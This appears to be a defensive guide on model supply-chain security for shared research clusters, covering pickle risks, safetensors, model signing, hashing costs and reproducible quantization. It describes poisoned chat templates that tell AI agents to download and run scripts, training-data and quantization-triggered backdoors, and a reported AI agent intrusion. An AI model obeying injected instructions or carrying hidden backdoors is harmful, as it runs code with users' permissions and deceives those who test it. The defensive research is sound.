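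PickleBall adds little computing time. Making the lists for a library took a median of 14 seconds, and loading a model typically took about 2 per cent longer. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them, and someone has to repeat the analysis when a library changes. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their test because it needs a separate setup for each library.

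It is also unclear how well PickleBall would withstand an attacker who studied it. A malicious file can still call the permitted functions, and some combination of them might do harm, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. PickleBall also assumes that the library itself is genuine, so it doesn't protect a student who has installed a poisoned version.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

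A safetensors file consists of the weights and a header that lists each table's name, number type, size and position in the file. It contains no instructions or function names, so loading it only copies numbers into memory. The loader also checks that the tables fill the file exactly, so nobody can hide a program after the last table. For example, if the header lists one table of two rows and three columns, with two bytes for each number, the weights must take up 12 bytes. If they take up 20, the loader refuses the file. GGUF loaders ignore extra data after the last table, and Düzgün found a Windows program hidden in that position in two of the malicious models.

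Storing weights as safetensors removes the danger of code in the weights file, but the weights may still make the model behave harmfully, for instance by producing insecure code after a certain phrase. The rest of the repository may also contain code. The second model in JFrog's case had no weights file to scan, and all the malware was in Python files. Some repositories list packages for users to install, and one of these could be poisoned. Others keep the old pickle file next to its safetensors replacement, and an older script may still load the pickle.

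The chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, can also be harmful. Repositories with safetensors weights have one too. In some of the models Düzgün found, when the user typed a certain phrase, the template secretly added an instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. In others, it added an instruction for the model to start every answer with a command that the user might copy. The template itself didn't need to run any commands on the computer. If the student connects such a model to an agent that can use her cluster account, the agent may run the script with her permissions.

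Finally, the software that loads models can have flaws. In June 2026, Underhill (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* a flaw that let malicious models run code. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that three other flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, let a malicious repository run its code despite the safeguard against custom code.

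### Rules a shared platform can enforce

A cluster's staff can't remove pickle from Python, because PyTorch and many other programs use it, but they can control which models the platform downloads. One way is to send all requests through a proxy, a server that fetches files from the Hub for users. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example rule that rejects every model the Hub's scanner hasn't marked as safe. The scanner tests suggest that this would stop familiar malware but let much of the rest through. A safer rule would accept weights only as safetensors and hold back custom Python files until somebody has read them.

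A platform should also keep the hashes of the models it downloads, separately from the proxy, so that it can tell later whether the Hub's copies have changed. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's own production systems.

For models that exist only as pickles, staff can convert each one once and share the result:

1. They download a fixed revision and record its hashes.
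2. They load the pickle in a temporary container with no network connection and no keys, using PyTorch's weights-only loader if it accepts the file.
3. They save the weights as safetensors and discard the container.
4. They load the new file in a clean environment and compare its answers with the original's on a few test inputs, running the original in isolation again.
5. They put the converted model in a directory that users can read but not change.

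Step 2 needs isolation because the conversion itself can trigger the malicious code. A signature on the original file doesn't cover the converted one, as with a Docker image converted to SIF. The process does save storage, because users can share one converted copy. A model with seven billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so separate copies for twenty students would take about 280 gigabytes.

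Some models can't go through this process because they need custom code or objects other than weights. The student can run those as she would an outdated container image, with an empty home directory and no internet access. She has to keep these restrictions for the whole job, because custom code keeps running after the model has loaded. The restrictions protect her keys, but the code can still falsify the results it writes.

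These rules work only if users get their models through the platform. If the student copies a pickle from her laptop, the file bypasses the proxy. A platform can enforce a complete ban on pickles only where it controls the loading program, for example on a server that runs models for users who send it questions. On an ordinary cluster, staff can make the safe copy the most convenient one and keep PyTorch up to date in the software they provide. For users who still need pickles, staff can add Fickling's loader, which limits a file to a list of safe imports and takes one line of code, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025).

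### Old checkpoints and unusual architectures

These rules are most inconvenient for people with old checkpoints, the files that save a model's state during or after training. A checkpoint from a former student may contain settings and other objects that PyTorch's loader rejects. The current student can allow the blocked functions one by one, but she has to work out for herself which are safe. If that takes too long, she can turn off the protection with a single option.

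Old pickles also refer to parts of a library by name, and those names can change. One PyAnnote model in the PickleBall test failed because it needed something that only earlier versions of the library had used. Anyone converting such a file may first have to find and install software from several years ago. Groups would do well to convert the checkpoints they care about while the original software still runs. Safetensors stores only the weights and some descriptive text, so anyone who wants to resume training has to save the remaining settings separately.

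Library developers face a similar choice between safety and keeping old models usable. When Liu and colleagues reported unsafe loading in NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building language and speech models, Nvidia fixed one problem and postponed another for a year, saying it was "unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". The developers of Keras, another machine learning library, fixed the problem reported to them.

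Converting a model with an unusual architecture to safetensors isn't enough, because the model still needs its Python files to run. If a platform bans custom code, researchers must wait until Transformers supports the architecture, which may never happen for a small project. If the platform allows custom code, somebody has to read the files, which may be several hundred lines of dense mathematics, and approve a specific revision. If the developers later correct a mistake in the model, researchers can't use the correction until somebody has read the code again.

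## Signing model files: the OpenSSF specification and the cost of checking

A signature can show whether a weights file came from the publisher named on the model's page and whether someone has altered it since. Safetensors keeps code out of the file but doesn't show either of these things. A release is usually a folder containing settings, a chat template and several large weight files. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine this month's weights with last year's settings, and every signature would still be valid.

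OpenSSF, the industry body that maintains Scorecard, has a standard for signing the folder as a whole. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a signing tool, and the written format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), followed two months later.

### One signature for the whole folder

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how a publisher signs a model:

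1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the files' names and hashes into one list, called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a plain private key, a key that comes with an organisation's certificate, or a short-lived Sigstore key tied to a login identity.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file, and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

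The manifest for a small language model might look like this:

```
config.json                         2f9a...
chat_template.jinja                 90c7...
model-00001-of-00002.safetensors    d25f...
model-00002-of-00002.safetensors    71be...
```

The student downloads the signature file along with the model and runs the tool with the key, certificate or identity she expects. The tool checks the signature, hashes her files and compares the results with the manifest. The check fails if any file has changed or is missing, and normally also if the folder contains a file that isn't in the manifest.

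Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore identities as the default, mainly because the public log lets a company notice when an insider has signed a model in its name. This protection depends on Sigstore's own software. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. Its July 2025 post, *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, calls NGC the first major model hub to offer model signing. Signed models have a "Signed" badge on their pages. Meta's Llama 3.1 has one, but users check its signature against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but users still have to trust that NVIDIA copied Meta's files correctly.

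NVIDIA also supplies models through containers called NIM. These automatically check the hashes of the files they download, but users have to verify the signature themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the user finds the 64-character code for her version of the model and looks up the matching catalogue tag in a file inside the container. She then downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the check. The certificate comes from the same service as the model, which carries the same risk as downloading Spack's keys from its cache. Cluster staff can reduce this risk by saving the certificate once and reusing that copy for later checks.

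The checking tool is itself a Python package from PyPI. NVIDIA recommends installing it with pip's hash check turned on.

IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, and Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all its Command models there. IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns that later versions may break existing uses. It gives one email address as the signing identity, but IBM's *granitelib core r1.0*, the page for a set of add-on weights, gives another, so the student has to look up the right identity for each release.

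Hugging Face appears to leave users to check these signatures themselves. Two of its features are easy to confuse with model signing. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how an uploader can prove that she made a particular change to a repository. Hugging Face also describes a newer command, `hf cache verify`, which compares the files on a user's computer with the hashes on the Hub. The command detects damaged downloads and later changes to the local copy, but it would not detect a model that an attacker had replaced on the Hub before the user downloaded it, because the Hub's hashes would match the replacement.

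Other hubs vary. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares five, including PyTorch Hub, which loads models straight from GitHub repositories.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, has tried handling signatures for both uploaders and downloaders. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which a researcher uploads a model through the ordinary page, and Kaggle signs it under her Kaggle identity and displays the result. This takes researchers almost no effort, but the signature covers the model only from the moment of upload and does not protect against someone who has stolen the account.

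### Signed weights with an unsigned template

Weights make up nearly all of a model's size, so a publisher might sign only those. An attacker could then change the smaller files, which also affect what the user sees, without invalidating the signature. These files include the chat template, the settings that control how the software loads the model and produces an answer, and, in many projects, a wrapper script that prepares the question and formats the reply.

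Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what an attacker could do by changing the wrapper and settings but not the models. They split a hidden function between the two files. The wrapper contained the code and a disguised marker, and the settings contained values the code needed before it would act. When both parts matched, the wrapper altered the model's finished answer, for example by adding a banner. A scanner that examined one file at a time was less likely to recognise the combination.

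In the main test, on five recent models, the alteration appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of cases without a defence. When the team signed the weights but not the wrapper or settings, the rate fell to 75 to 82 per cent. The drop is weak evidence that partial signing helps, because checking the weights doesn't cover the files that contain the hidden function. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100 per cent to the way different tasks format, read and filter the output.

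Ordinary performance tests would probably miss such a change. On six of the seven datasets, the models' scores moved by less than two percentage points. The exception was the image-caption dataset, where the test compared the whole text and so detected the added words.

The attack is harder to carry out in practice than these numbers suggest, because somebody must supply a secret key when the program starts, and an attacker can't easily arrange that on a stranger's computer. The poisoned chat templates that Düzgün found on Hugging Face had a simpler trigger, a phrase the user typed, and signing only the weights would not have exposed them either.

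If the publisher signs the whole release, the manifest includes the hashes of the wrapper, settings and template. An attacker who changes one of them and re-uploads the folder can't produce a matching manifest with the publisher's signature. Arif and colleagues argue from logic, not measurement, that this blocks the attack "by construction". Their argument holds only if the student also checks who signed the release.

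She can also weaken the check by accident. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the signing tool has an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient if she keeps notes or results beside the model, but it would also let through an extra template or Python file, which the loading software might then use.

Signing everything makes small changes more work. The publisher must re-sign the whole release after correcting one line of a chat template, and the student's folder fails verification if she changes a setting for an experiment. She can avoid this by leaving the original folder unchanged and storing her settings elsewhere.

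### Backdoors from before the signature

Suppose an attacker slips a few hundred examples into a laboratory's training data, and the finished model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. The laboratory doesn't notice and signs the model. The student's check correctly succeeds, because she has exactly the files the laboratory released. Google (2025) states that the guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

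Signing earlier leaves less time for tampering. NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, so someone could replace the weights after training but before signing. Sigstore's developers want the training program to sign the model automatically when it saves the weights. Users could then detect if the weights were replaced later, but the signature would not protect against bad training data or an attacker who already controls the training machine.

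Anyone who changes a model can also sign the result. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest maker of compressed copies can put a valid signature on a backdoored copy.

### Bills of materials and training records

A model bill of materials extends the SBOM to models. It can list the datasets, the software, the model's licence and any older model it builds on. CycloneDX, a common SBOM format, has a version for machine learning.

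Such a list is useful because software can act on it. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) set up a Kubernetes cluster that reads a model's bill of materials before accepting the model. The cluster rejected a validly signed model because of its licence. A shared platform could use the same method to find every model trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

The person or program that writes the list can leave out a dataset or enter the wrong licence, and a signature shows only who issued the list, not whether it is accurate. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) makes the same objection to the model descriptions on Hugging Face, which users have no certain way to verify.

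Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) proposes signed records of a model's origin and every later change to it, and lets users decide which records to require. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, go further and have the training machine produce the records itself. At each stage, such as preparing data or training, Atlas does the following:

1. It hashes everything that goes in, including the dataset, the code and any earlier model.
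2. It runs the work inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected area that the attestable-builds prototype used.
3. It hashes the results and signs a record of the whole stage with a key from the protected hardware.
4. It adds the record to a public log. The record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a reader can follow the chain back to the original data.

The prototype fine-tuned two kinds of small text model. In preliminary tests, training took less than 8 per cent longer. Saving earlier results and checking several parts at once cut verification time by up to half.

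An Atlas record could show that a contractor used the dataset it promised and didn't skip a stage, but not that the dataset was clean. If the dataset contained poisoned examples before the first hash, every record in the chain will still be correct. Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the people who run the log and the checking service. Spoczynski and colleagues leave out physical attacks on the machines, which matter if the student doesn't trust the data centre's staff.

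Atlas would be hard to adopt on research clusters at present. The prototype relies on protected areas in the main processor, and support for proving what happened on a GPU is still limited. Training across several protected machines is future work. Spoczynski and colleagues also warn that older cluster schedulers often can't monitor jobs in enough detail.

### How long it takes to hash a model

Checking a signature on a manifest takes a fraction of a second. Nearly all the verification time goes into hashing the weights, because the tool has to read every byte.

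Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019 with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. If each weight takes up 4 bytes, this gives a rough speed for larger models:

```
size of GPT2-XL      1.6 billion × 4 bytes    = 6.4 GB
speed                6.4 GB / 26 s            = about 0.25 GB per second
1 TB checkpoint      1,000 GB / 0.246 GB/s    = 4,063 s, or about 68 minutes
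```

Gan and Ghodsi's own table lists the model at 8.6 GB. At that size, the speed would be 0.33 GB per second, and 1 TB would take about 50 minutes. The 26 seconds is also the slowest result among several hash functions. Modern Intel and AMD processors have instructions for SHA-256, the function OMS manifests commonly use, so a real check should be faster.

Large models usually come as many files, and OMS records a separate hash for each one. A computer can therefore hash several files at once and still get the same manifest. With sixteen processor cores and files of similar size, the times at the slower speed become:

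| Model | Size | One core | Sixteen cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 6.4 GB | 26 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 7 billion weights at 16 bits | 14 GB | 57 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 70 billion weights at 16 bits | 140 GB | 9.5 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Large training checkpoint | 1 TB | 68 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

The last column assumes that the storage can supply about 4 GB per second. If the cluster's file system delivers only 1 GB per second to that computer, the large checkpoint takes at least 17 minutes however many cores are free. A model stored as one file doesn't gain from this method, because an ordinary hash function must finish each piece before it starts the next.

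### Hashing on the GPU

Sentry, which Gan and Ghodsi presented in October 2025, avoids that limit by dividing the weights themselves into blocks. It hashes the blocks in the GPU's memory, where the model has to be loaded anyway.

One of Sentry's methods is a Merkle tree, the structure CernVM-FS uses for its catalogues. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block in a separate GPU thread. It then hashes the results in pairs until one remains. At 6.4 GB, GPT2-XL has about 780,000 blocks, which take 20 rounds of pairing. Within each round, the GPU can hash the pairs in parallel.

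The other method, lattice hashing, adds the blocks' hashes together. A toy version keeps only the last two digits of the sum:

```
three blocks with hashes 64, 83 and 29     64 + 83 + 29 = 176    total 76
the second block changes to hash 15        76 - 83 + 15 = 8      total 08
```

The second line gives the same answer as adding 64, 15 and 29 from scratch, so Sentry can update the total without reading the unchanged blocks. The real version adds 32 numbers for each block instead of one. For a model, Sentry includes each block's position in its hash, because otherwise an attacker could swap two blocks without changing the total.

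Being able to add in any order is especially useful for training data, which programs usually shuffle. Sentry keeps a running total for each source while the data passes through the GPU. But it can compare the total with the signed value only after the last batch, and by then the job will already have trained once on any altered examples.

A GPU computed a model's tree hash up to 269 times as fast as a CPU, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL using the hash function SHA-3. If the 26-second figure comes from the same test, the GPU took about a tenth of a second. With SHA-256, the speed-up was at most 30 times on the same GPU and 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Some ways of arranging the work were barely faster than the CPU.

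Gan and Ghodsi ran the main tests on an Nvidia RTX A6000 with 48 GB of memory and compared the results with ordinary sequential hashing on a 64-core AMD processor. Sequential hashing can use only one core at a time, so the sixteen-core method in the table would be a fairer comparison for a large model. The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL, is far smaller than current models. For GPT2-XL, the fastest method needed only 54 MB of extra memory, while a simpler method that first copied all the weights together needed 8.6 GB.

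Sentry also requires publishers to cooperate, because it hashes the weights as they are arranged in GPU memory, and the result can't match the file hashes in an existing OMS manifest. Sentry doesn't check the settings and chat template, which need a separate check. And if the model is a pickle, any malicious code in it may already have run by the time the weights reach the GPU.

Gan and Ghodsi assume that the publisher's and user's computers, and the system that ties keys to identities, are secure. An intruder with root on the compute node could replace Sentry. When a publisher signs a model, Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory. On a cluster that doesn't clear its GPUs between jobs, the next user might be able to recover that key, so a short-lived key is much safer.

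### Checking once or at every load

Cluster operators can avoid most of the work of checking models by checking each one when it enters a shared cache. Companies increasingly work this way, and *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) describes how they put an approved catalogue between Hugging Face and their own systems. Microsoft Azure, for example, requires safetensors files and a security scan before it imports a model from the Hub.

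If twenty students each load a 14 GB model ten times a day, checking it at every load, at 57 seconds a time, would add more than three hours of combined waiting a day. A job that had reserved eight GPUs would leave them all idle during each check. Checking the model once, when it enters the cache, takes 57 seconds in total, and staff can find the right identity on everyone's behalf.

A single check doesn't protect the cached copy, which a careless administrator, a failing disk or an intruder could alter months later. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's models. They therefore want a check before every use. Maruseac gives the same advice in OpenSSF's case study: "verify it every time you use it".

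Even when a tool checks model files immediately before loading, an attacker could swap them before the loading program reads them again from the shared file system. Sentry avoids this by hashing the copy in GPU memory that the job is about to use. If publishers signed hashes of this kind, checking them at every load would add little to the time it takes to read the model from disk.

Until then, a sensible arrangement is to check the signature when a model enters the cache, make the cache read-only for users, and keep the manifest on another machine. Staff can use idle processors to rehash the whole cache overnight or weekly. It is also reasonable for a student to take an extra minute to check her copy before starting a month of training or publishing a result.

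Many models have no signature, and refusing them would cut researchers off from much of the Hub. When such a model arrives, staff can make and sign their own manifest, which lets them detect any later change to the cached copy.

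## Quantized models: can a user check that a file came from the signed original?

Even when a publisher has signed a model, many researchers run a compressed copy that somebody else made. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 GB, which is more than most single GPUs can hold. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A common 4-bit version of such a model takes up 43.1 GB, according to *quantize*, the guide to the conversion tool in llama.cpp, a popular free program for running language models.

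The quantized copy has different bytes, so the signature on the original doesn't cover it. The student had the same problem when she converted a Docker image to a SIF file, but that conversion left the programs inside unchanged, while quantization changes nearly every weight.

### A block of weights, a scale and 4-bit codes

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes the formats llama.cpp offers. In one of the simplest, the program divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one number, the scale, for each block. It then replaces each weight with a 4-bit code, a whole number from −8 to 7. To run the model, it multiplies the codes by the scale. Here is a shortened block of four weights with a scale of 0.07:

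```
original weight    0.22    -0.36    0.05    0.49
code                  3       -5       1       7
code × scale       0.21    -0.35    0.07    0.49
```

A more elaborate format, Q4_K_M, handles weights in groups of 256 and keeps some of the model's tables at higher precision. In Kurt's tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, it shrank the file by 69 per cent, while the average score on five benchmarks fell only from 69.5 to 69.2.

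For Q4_K_M, the program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest rounding error. The person converting the model can also supply an importance matrix, a file of statistics from running the model on sample text, so that the search prioritizes accuracy for the weights that matter most. Both the search and the matrix affect the bytes in the copy.

### Why two valid signatures are not enough

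Suppose a laboratory signs its model, a volunteer quantizes it and uploads the result as a GGUF file, and a student downloads that file. The laboratory's signature covers the original files, which she doesn't have. She could download those too and verify the signature successfully, but that would give her no information about the volunteer's file.

The volunteer's signature would show only who published the quantized copy, since a dishonest volunteer can sign an altered one. To check that the copy came from the signed original without trusting the volunteer, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the copy.

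A user has to trust fewer people if the original publisher makes the quantized copies. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that converts IBM's Granite models to GGUF, tests them and publishes them. Usually, though, a third party converts the model.

### What 198 popular repositories disclose

Liu and Tsai examined how often an outsider could repeat such a conversion. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each repository, preferably the Q4_K_M version, and downloaded only its header.

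A file counted as verifiable if an outsider could get the original weights and any importance matrix, and if the publisher had recorded the conversion program's version and build environment. The build environment includes the compiler (which turns source code into a working program), the processor type and the arithmetic settings. None of the 198 files met all of these conditions.

| What the publisher provides | Repositories, of 198 |
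|---|---|
| Everything on the list | 0 |
| The original weights and any importance matrix | 148 |
| The same, with full-precision weights in the same repository | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, on the model's page | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting | 0 |

The figure of 148 is an upper limit because, for fine-tuned models, Liu and Tsai accepted the public weights of the parent model, and nobody could rebuild the fine-tuned copy from those. Of the 19 repositories that give the release, 18 use the standard page templates of two publishers, so they don't show that giving it is a general habit.

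The zero is partly due to the file format. The GGUF specification from ggml, the project behind the format, has standard fields for the name of the person who quantized the model and the address of the source, but none for the conversion program's release, the compiler or the build settings. The field `general.quantization_version` gives the version of the storage format, not of the conversion program. Publishers can add custom fields under a community prefix, so they could record the build environment without waiting for a new specification.

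The audit measured how much publishers write down, so files that scored zero may still be reproducible. An outsider can guess the missing settings, and a matching hash confirms that the guess was right. For some formats, the build environment may not matter. The audit's standard is lower than that of Debian, which publishes a record of the build environment with its packages and reproduces about 96 per cent of them in tests.

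### The trial rebuilds

Liu and Tsai then took four of the 198 repositories and tried to rebuild two files from each, one in Q4_K_M and one in Q8_0, a simpler 8-bit format. All four repositories came from one publisher, bartowski, who shares the full-precision weights, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release. The researchers used x86 processors, the kind in most clusters, and ARM processors, the kind in recent Apple computers.

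Using only the information on the model's page, they could not reproduce any of the four Q4_K_M files. Two settings were missing. One was the recipe, which specifies the precision of each table. "Q4_K_M" is the name of a standard mixture, but for three of the models the publisher had changed the precision of between 75 and 100 tables. The page doesn't mention this, although a rebuilder can read the precisions from the header of the finished file. The other was an arithmetic setting in the compiler. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 335 tables, and the number that matched in its Q4_K_M file depended on both:

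| Conversion program | Standard recipe | Publisher's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ARM, default arithmetic | 140 | 193 |
| ARM, setting changed | 260 | 335 |
| x86, either setting | 260 | 335 |

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on ARM. The file that failed on both processor types came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts the program to the exact processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and setting for this file, and at best 170 of its 339 tables matched. The other two failures on ARM were harmless. In each, one table contained blocks of zeros that x86 and ARM store with different codes for the same numbers.

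These results show that the conversion can be repeatable, but not how often it is, because four repositories are a small sample and the publisher discloses more than most. A fifth repository, with a Granite model that the same publisher quantized, gave a similar result. Its Q4_K_M file matched in 263 of 363 tables with the standard recipe and in all 363 with the publisher's recipe.

The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text with the same llama.cpp release, and none of its 186 entries matched the published values exactly. The differences were tiny, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tables in the quantized model. Publishers therefore have to supply the matrix itself and its hash, not just a description of how they made it.

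The laboratory's signature usually covers safetensors files, which the volunteer has to convert to a full-precision GGUF file before quantizing. Liu and Tsai tested this conversion on one other model and reproduced the full-precision file exactly. But the publisher had quantized that model with the older llama.cpp release, and none of Liu and Tsai's rebuilds of the Q4_K_M copy matched the published one. They therefore did not trace any quantized copy back to the laboratory's files.

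### One rounding step

The arithmetic setting matters because computers keep only a limited number of digits. While searching for a scale, the program often multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Others can do both operations at once and round only at the end. With two significant digits, the methods give different answers:

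```
two roundings    1.7 × 1.3 = 2.21, rounded to 2.2      2.2 - 2.1 = 0.10
one rounding     1.7 × 1.3 = 2.21, kept in full        2.21 - 2.1 = 0.11
```

The real differences are far smaller, but they can affect which scale the program chooses when two are almost equally good. A different scale can change the codes in its block. Liu and Tsai tested this on a 1.5-billion-weight model, where the choice of method changed 0.22 per cent of the weights in the Q4_K_M copy, mostly by very little.

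Compiling the conversion program with the option `-ffp-contract=off` makes it always round twice. In tests of four formats, this increased the number that came out the same on ARM and x86 from one to four.

The option has almost no effect on quality. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens (words or parts of words). With the option, perplexity rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Quantization has a much larger effect, and Kurt measured a rise from 7.32 to 7.56, about 3 per cent, when converting Llama 3.1 to Q4_K_M. A contributor has proposed making the option llama.cpp's default, but as of September 2026 the developers had not accepted the proposal.

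### Comparing files that don't quite match

Liu and Tsai found that a checker would allow too much tampering if it accepted small differences between a rebuild and the published file and looked only for suspicious ones. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, an attacker could make about two million small, randomly placed changes without exceeding the differences that honest builds can produce.

A careful attacker needs far fewer changes. The researchers slightly changed the numbers that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, and none of their statistical tests detected the changes. Comparing exact hashes would have detected them every time, which is a good reason to make conversions repeatable rather than judge which differences look harmless.

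### How many random checks are enough

When a conversion is repeatable, a checker could try to save work by rebuilding only some of the blocks. If an attacker has altered a fraction *f* of them, one random check misses the tampering with probability 1 − *f*. All of *k* independent checks miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of detecting it is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If the attacker altered one block in a thousand, *f* is 0.001:

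```
  100 checks    1 - 0.999^100     =  9.5%
1,000 checks    1 - 0.999^1000    = 63.2%
3,000 checks    1 - 0.999^3000    = 95.0%
```

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights, so 3,000 checks cover only a small fraction of them. If the attacker altered only 100 blocks, a user would need about 810,000 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The change to a single word affected only a few blocks, so 3,000 random checks would almost certainly miss it.

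Sampling also saves less work than it seems to. An ordinary signature covers the hash of each complete file, so the checker has to download and hash all 14 GB of the original before she can trust that any block in it is genuine. She may as well then repeat the whole conversion, which takes less than a minute on a large server.

### Originals that turn harmful when compressed

Repeating the conversion can't detect an attack that is already in the original. In the example block, every weight between 0.175 and 0.245 gets the code 3. An attacker can set the first weight to any value in that range, which changes the original model but not the compressed copy.

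In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) used this freedom to hide harmful behaviour. They first trained a model to misbehave. Then they trained the full-precision version to behave well again, while limiting how far each weight could move so that most of the codes would stay the same. The published original behaves normally when tested, but the bad behaviour returns when an honest volunteer quantizes it.

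The method is harder to apply to formats such as Q4_K_M because the scale depends on all the weights in a block, so the attacker can't calculate the safe ranges exactly. Egashira and colleagues estimated them from the rounding errors. They tested three language models and nine GGUF formats, and could target all nine formats with one set of weights. The quantized models produced insecure code more often than the originals, by 88.7 percentage points. They also inserted content the attacker had chosen more often, by 85.0 points, and refused harmless requests more often, by 30.1 points.

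In such a case, the laboratory's signature is valid and a rebuild matches the volunteer's file bit for bit. The best defence is to test the compressed copy as well as the original, though testers may miss behaviour they aren't looking for. The attack takes some skill. In a preliminary attempt, Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a small model and did not get a working attack.

A user who rebuilds the file and compares only the weights would also miss a poisoned chat template, which a GGUF file stores beside them. Liu and Tsai left the part of the file that holds the template out of their trial comparisons, because the conversion program writes local file paths there. A user therefore has to compare the template separately. The trial covered only llama.cpp on CPUs, so other kinds of quantization may not be repeatable. Methods that run on GPUs may give different bytes each time.

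### Quantizing models on the platform

A shared platform can avoid most of these problems by making its own quantized copies. Staff check the signature on the original, convert it with a llama.cpp release they have chosen, test the result and put it in the read-only model cache. Users then have to trust the staff, as they already do for the rest of the system, instead of an unknown volunteer.

The computing cost is small. Kurt quantized the 8-billion-weight model to Q4_K_M in 42 seconds on a server with 96 processor cores. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, larger models take minutes:

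| Weights | Original at 16 bits | Q4_K_M copy | Time to quantize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4.9 GB | 42 seconds |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 43 GB | about 6 minutes |
| 405 billion | 813 GB | 249 GB | about 36 minutes |

These times don't include downloading the model, converting it to GGUF or testing it. For the 70-billion-weight model, the work also temporarily needs about 324 GB of storage, because the original, the full-precision GGUF file and the finished copy exist at the same time. The llama.cpp guide strongly recommends an importance matrix, which requires running the full model over a sample text. Kurt's conversions did not use one, so a platform could skip this step for formats where the loss of quality is acceptable.

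Staff time probably costs more. Researchers will ask for different formats, and a new kind of model may need a llama.cpp release that came out the same week. Students who don't want to wait can use a free service on Hugging Face that quantizes models without any setup. It updates its copy of llama.cpp every six hours, so two people who use it on the same day may get different files. They would also have to trust the service as they would a volunteer.

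A student who wants to repeat a published experiment needs the same community file that the first group used, rather than the platform's copy. Kurt compared two 5-bit formats that produced files of exactly the same size, and their scores on a test of school mathematics differed by 3.4 points, though some of that may be chance. Staff can keep the community file under its hash and label it as unverified.

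Staff who make their own quantized copies should record the hash of the original, the llama.cpp release, the compiler, the processor type, the arithmetic setting, the recipe and the hash of any importance matrix. They can keep this record beside the model or add it to the GGUF file under their own prefix. The tool ggufpacker already packages most of this information and has confirmed matching rebuilds on different machines. A second centre with the same record could repeat the conversion and publish whether its hash matched. Students at both centres could then rely on that comparison without downloading the original.

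## Secure data environments: what approved-package lists cost researchers

On an open cluster, staff can offer checked packages and models, but the student can still fetch her own. She loses much of that freedom if she wants to fine-tune her language model on hospital letters. The hospital won't let her copy the letters to a university cluster, so she has to work in a secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment or data safe haven. Approved researchers can analyse sensitive records there but can't take them away. She works through a remote desktop with no open internet connection, and staff check every file she wants to take out. They would normally release a table of averages but nothing about an individual patient.

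DARE UK, a British programme to connect these environments, surveyed 63 organisations in 2025 that together support nearly 7,000 active projects a year. Their systems increasingly support AI training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous biological data in such environments, so that approved teams can train models on it without making it widely available.

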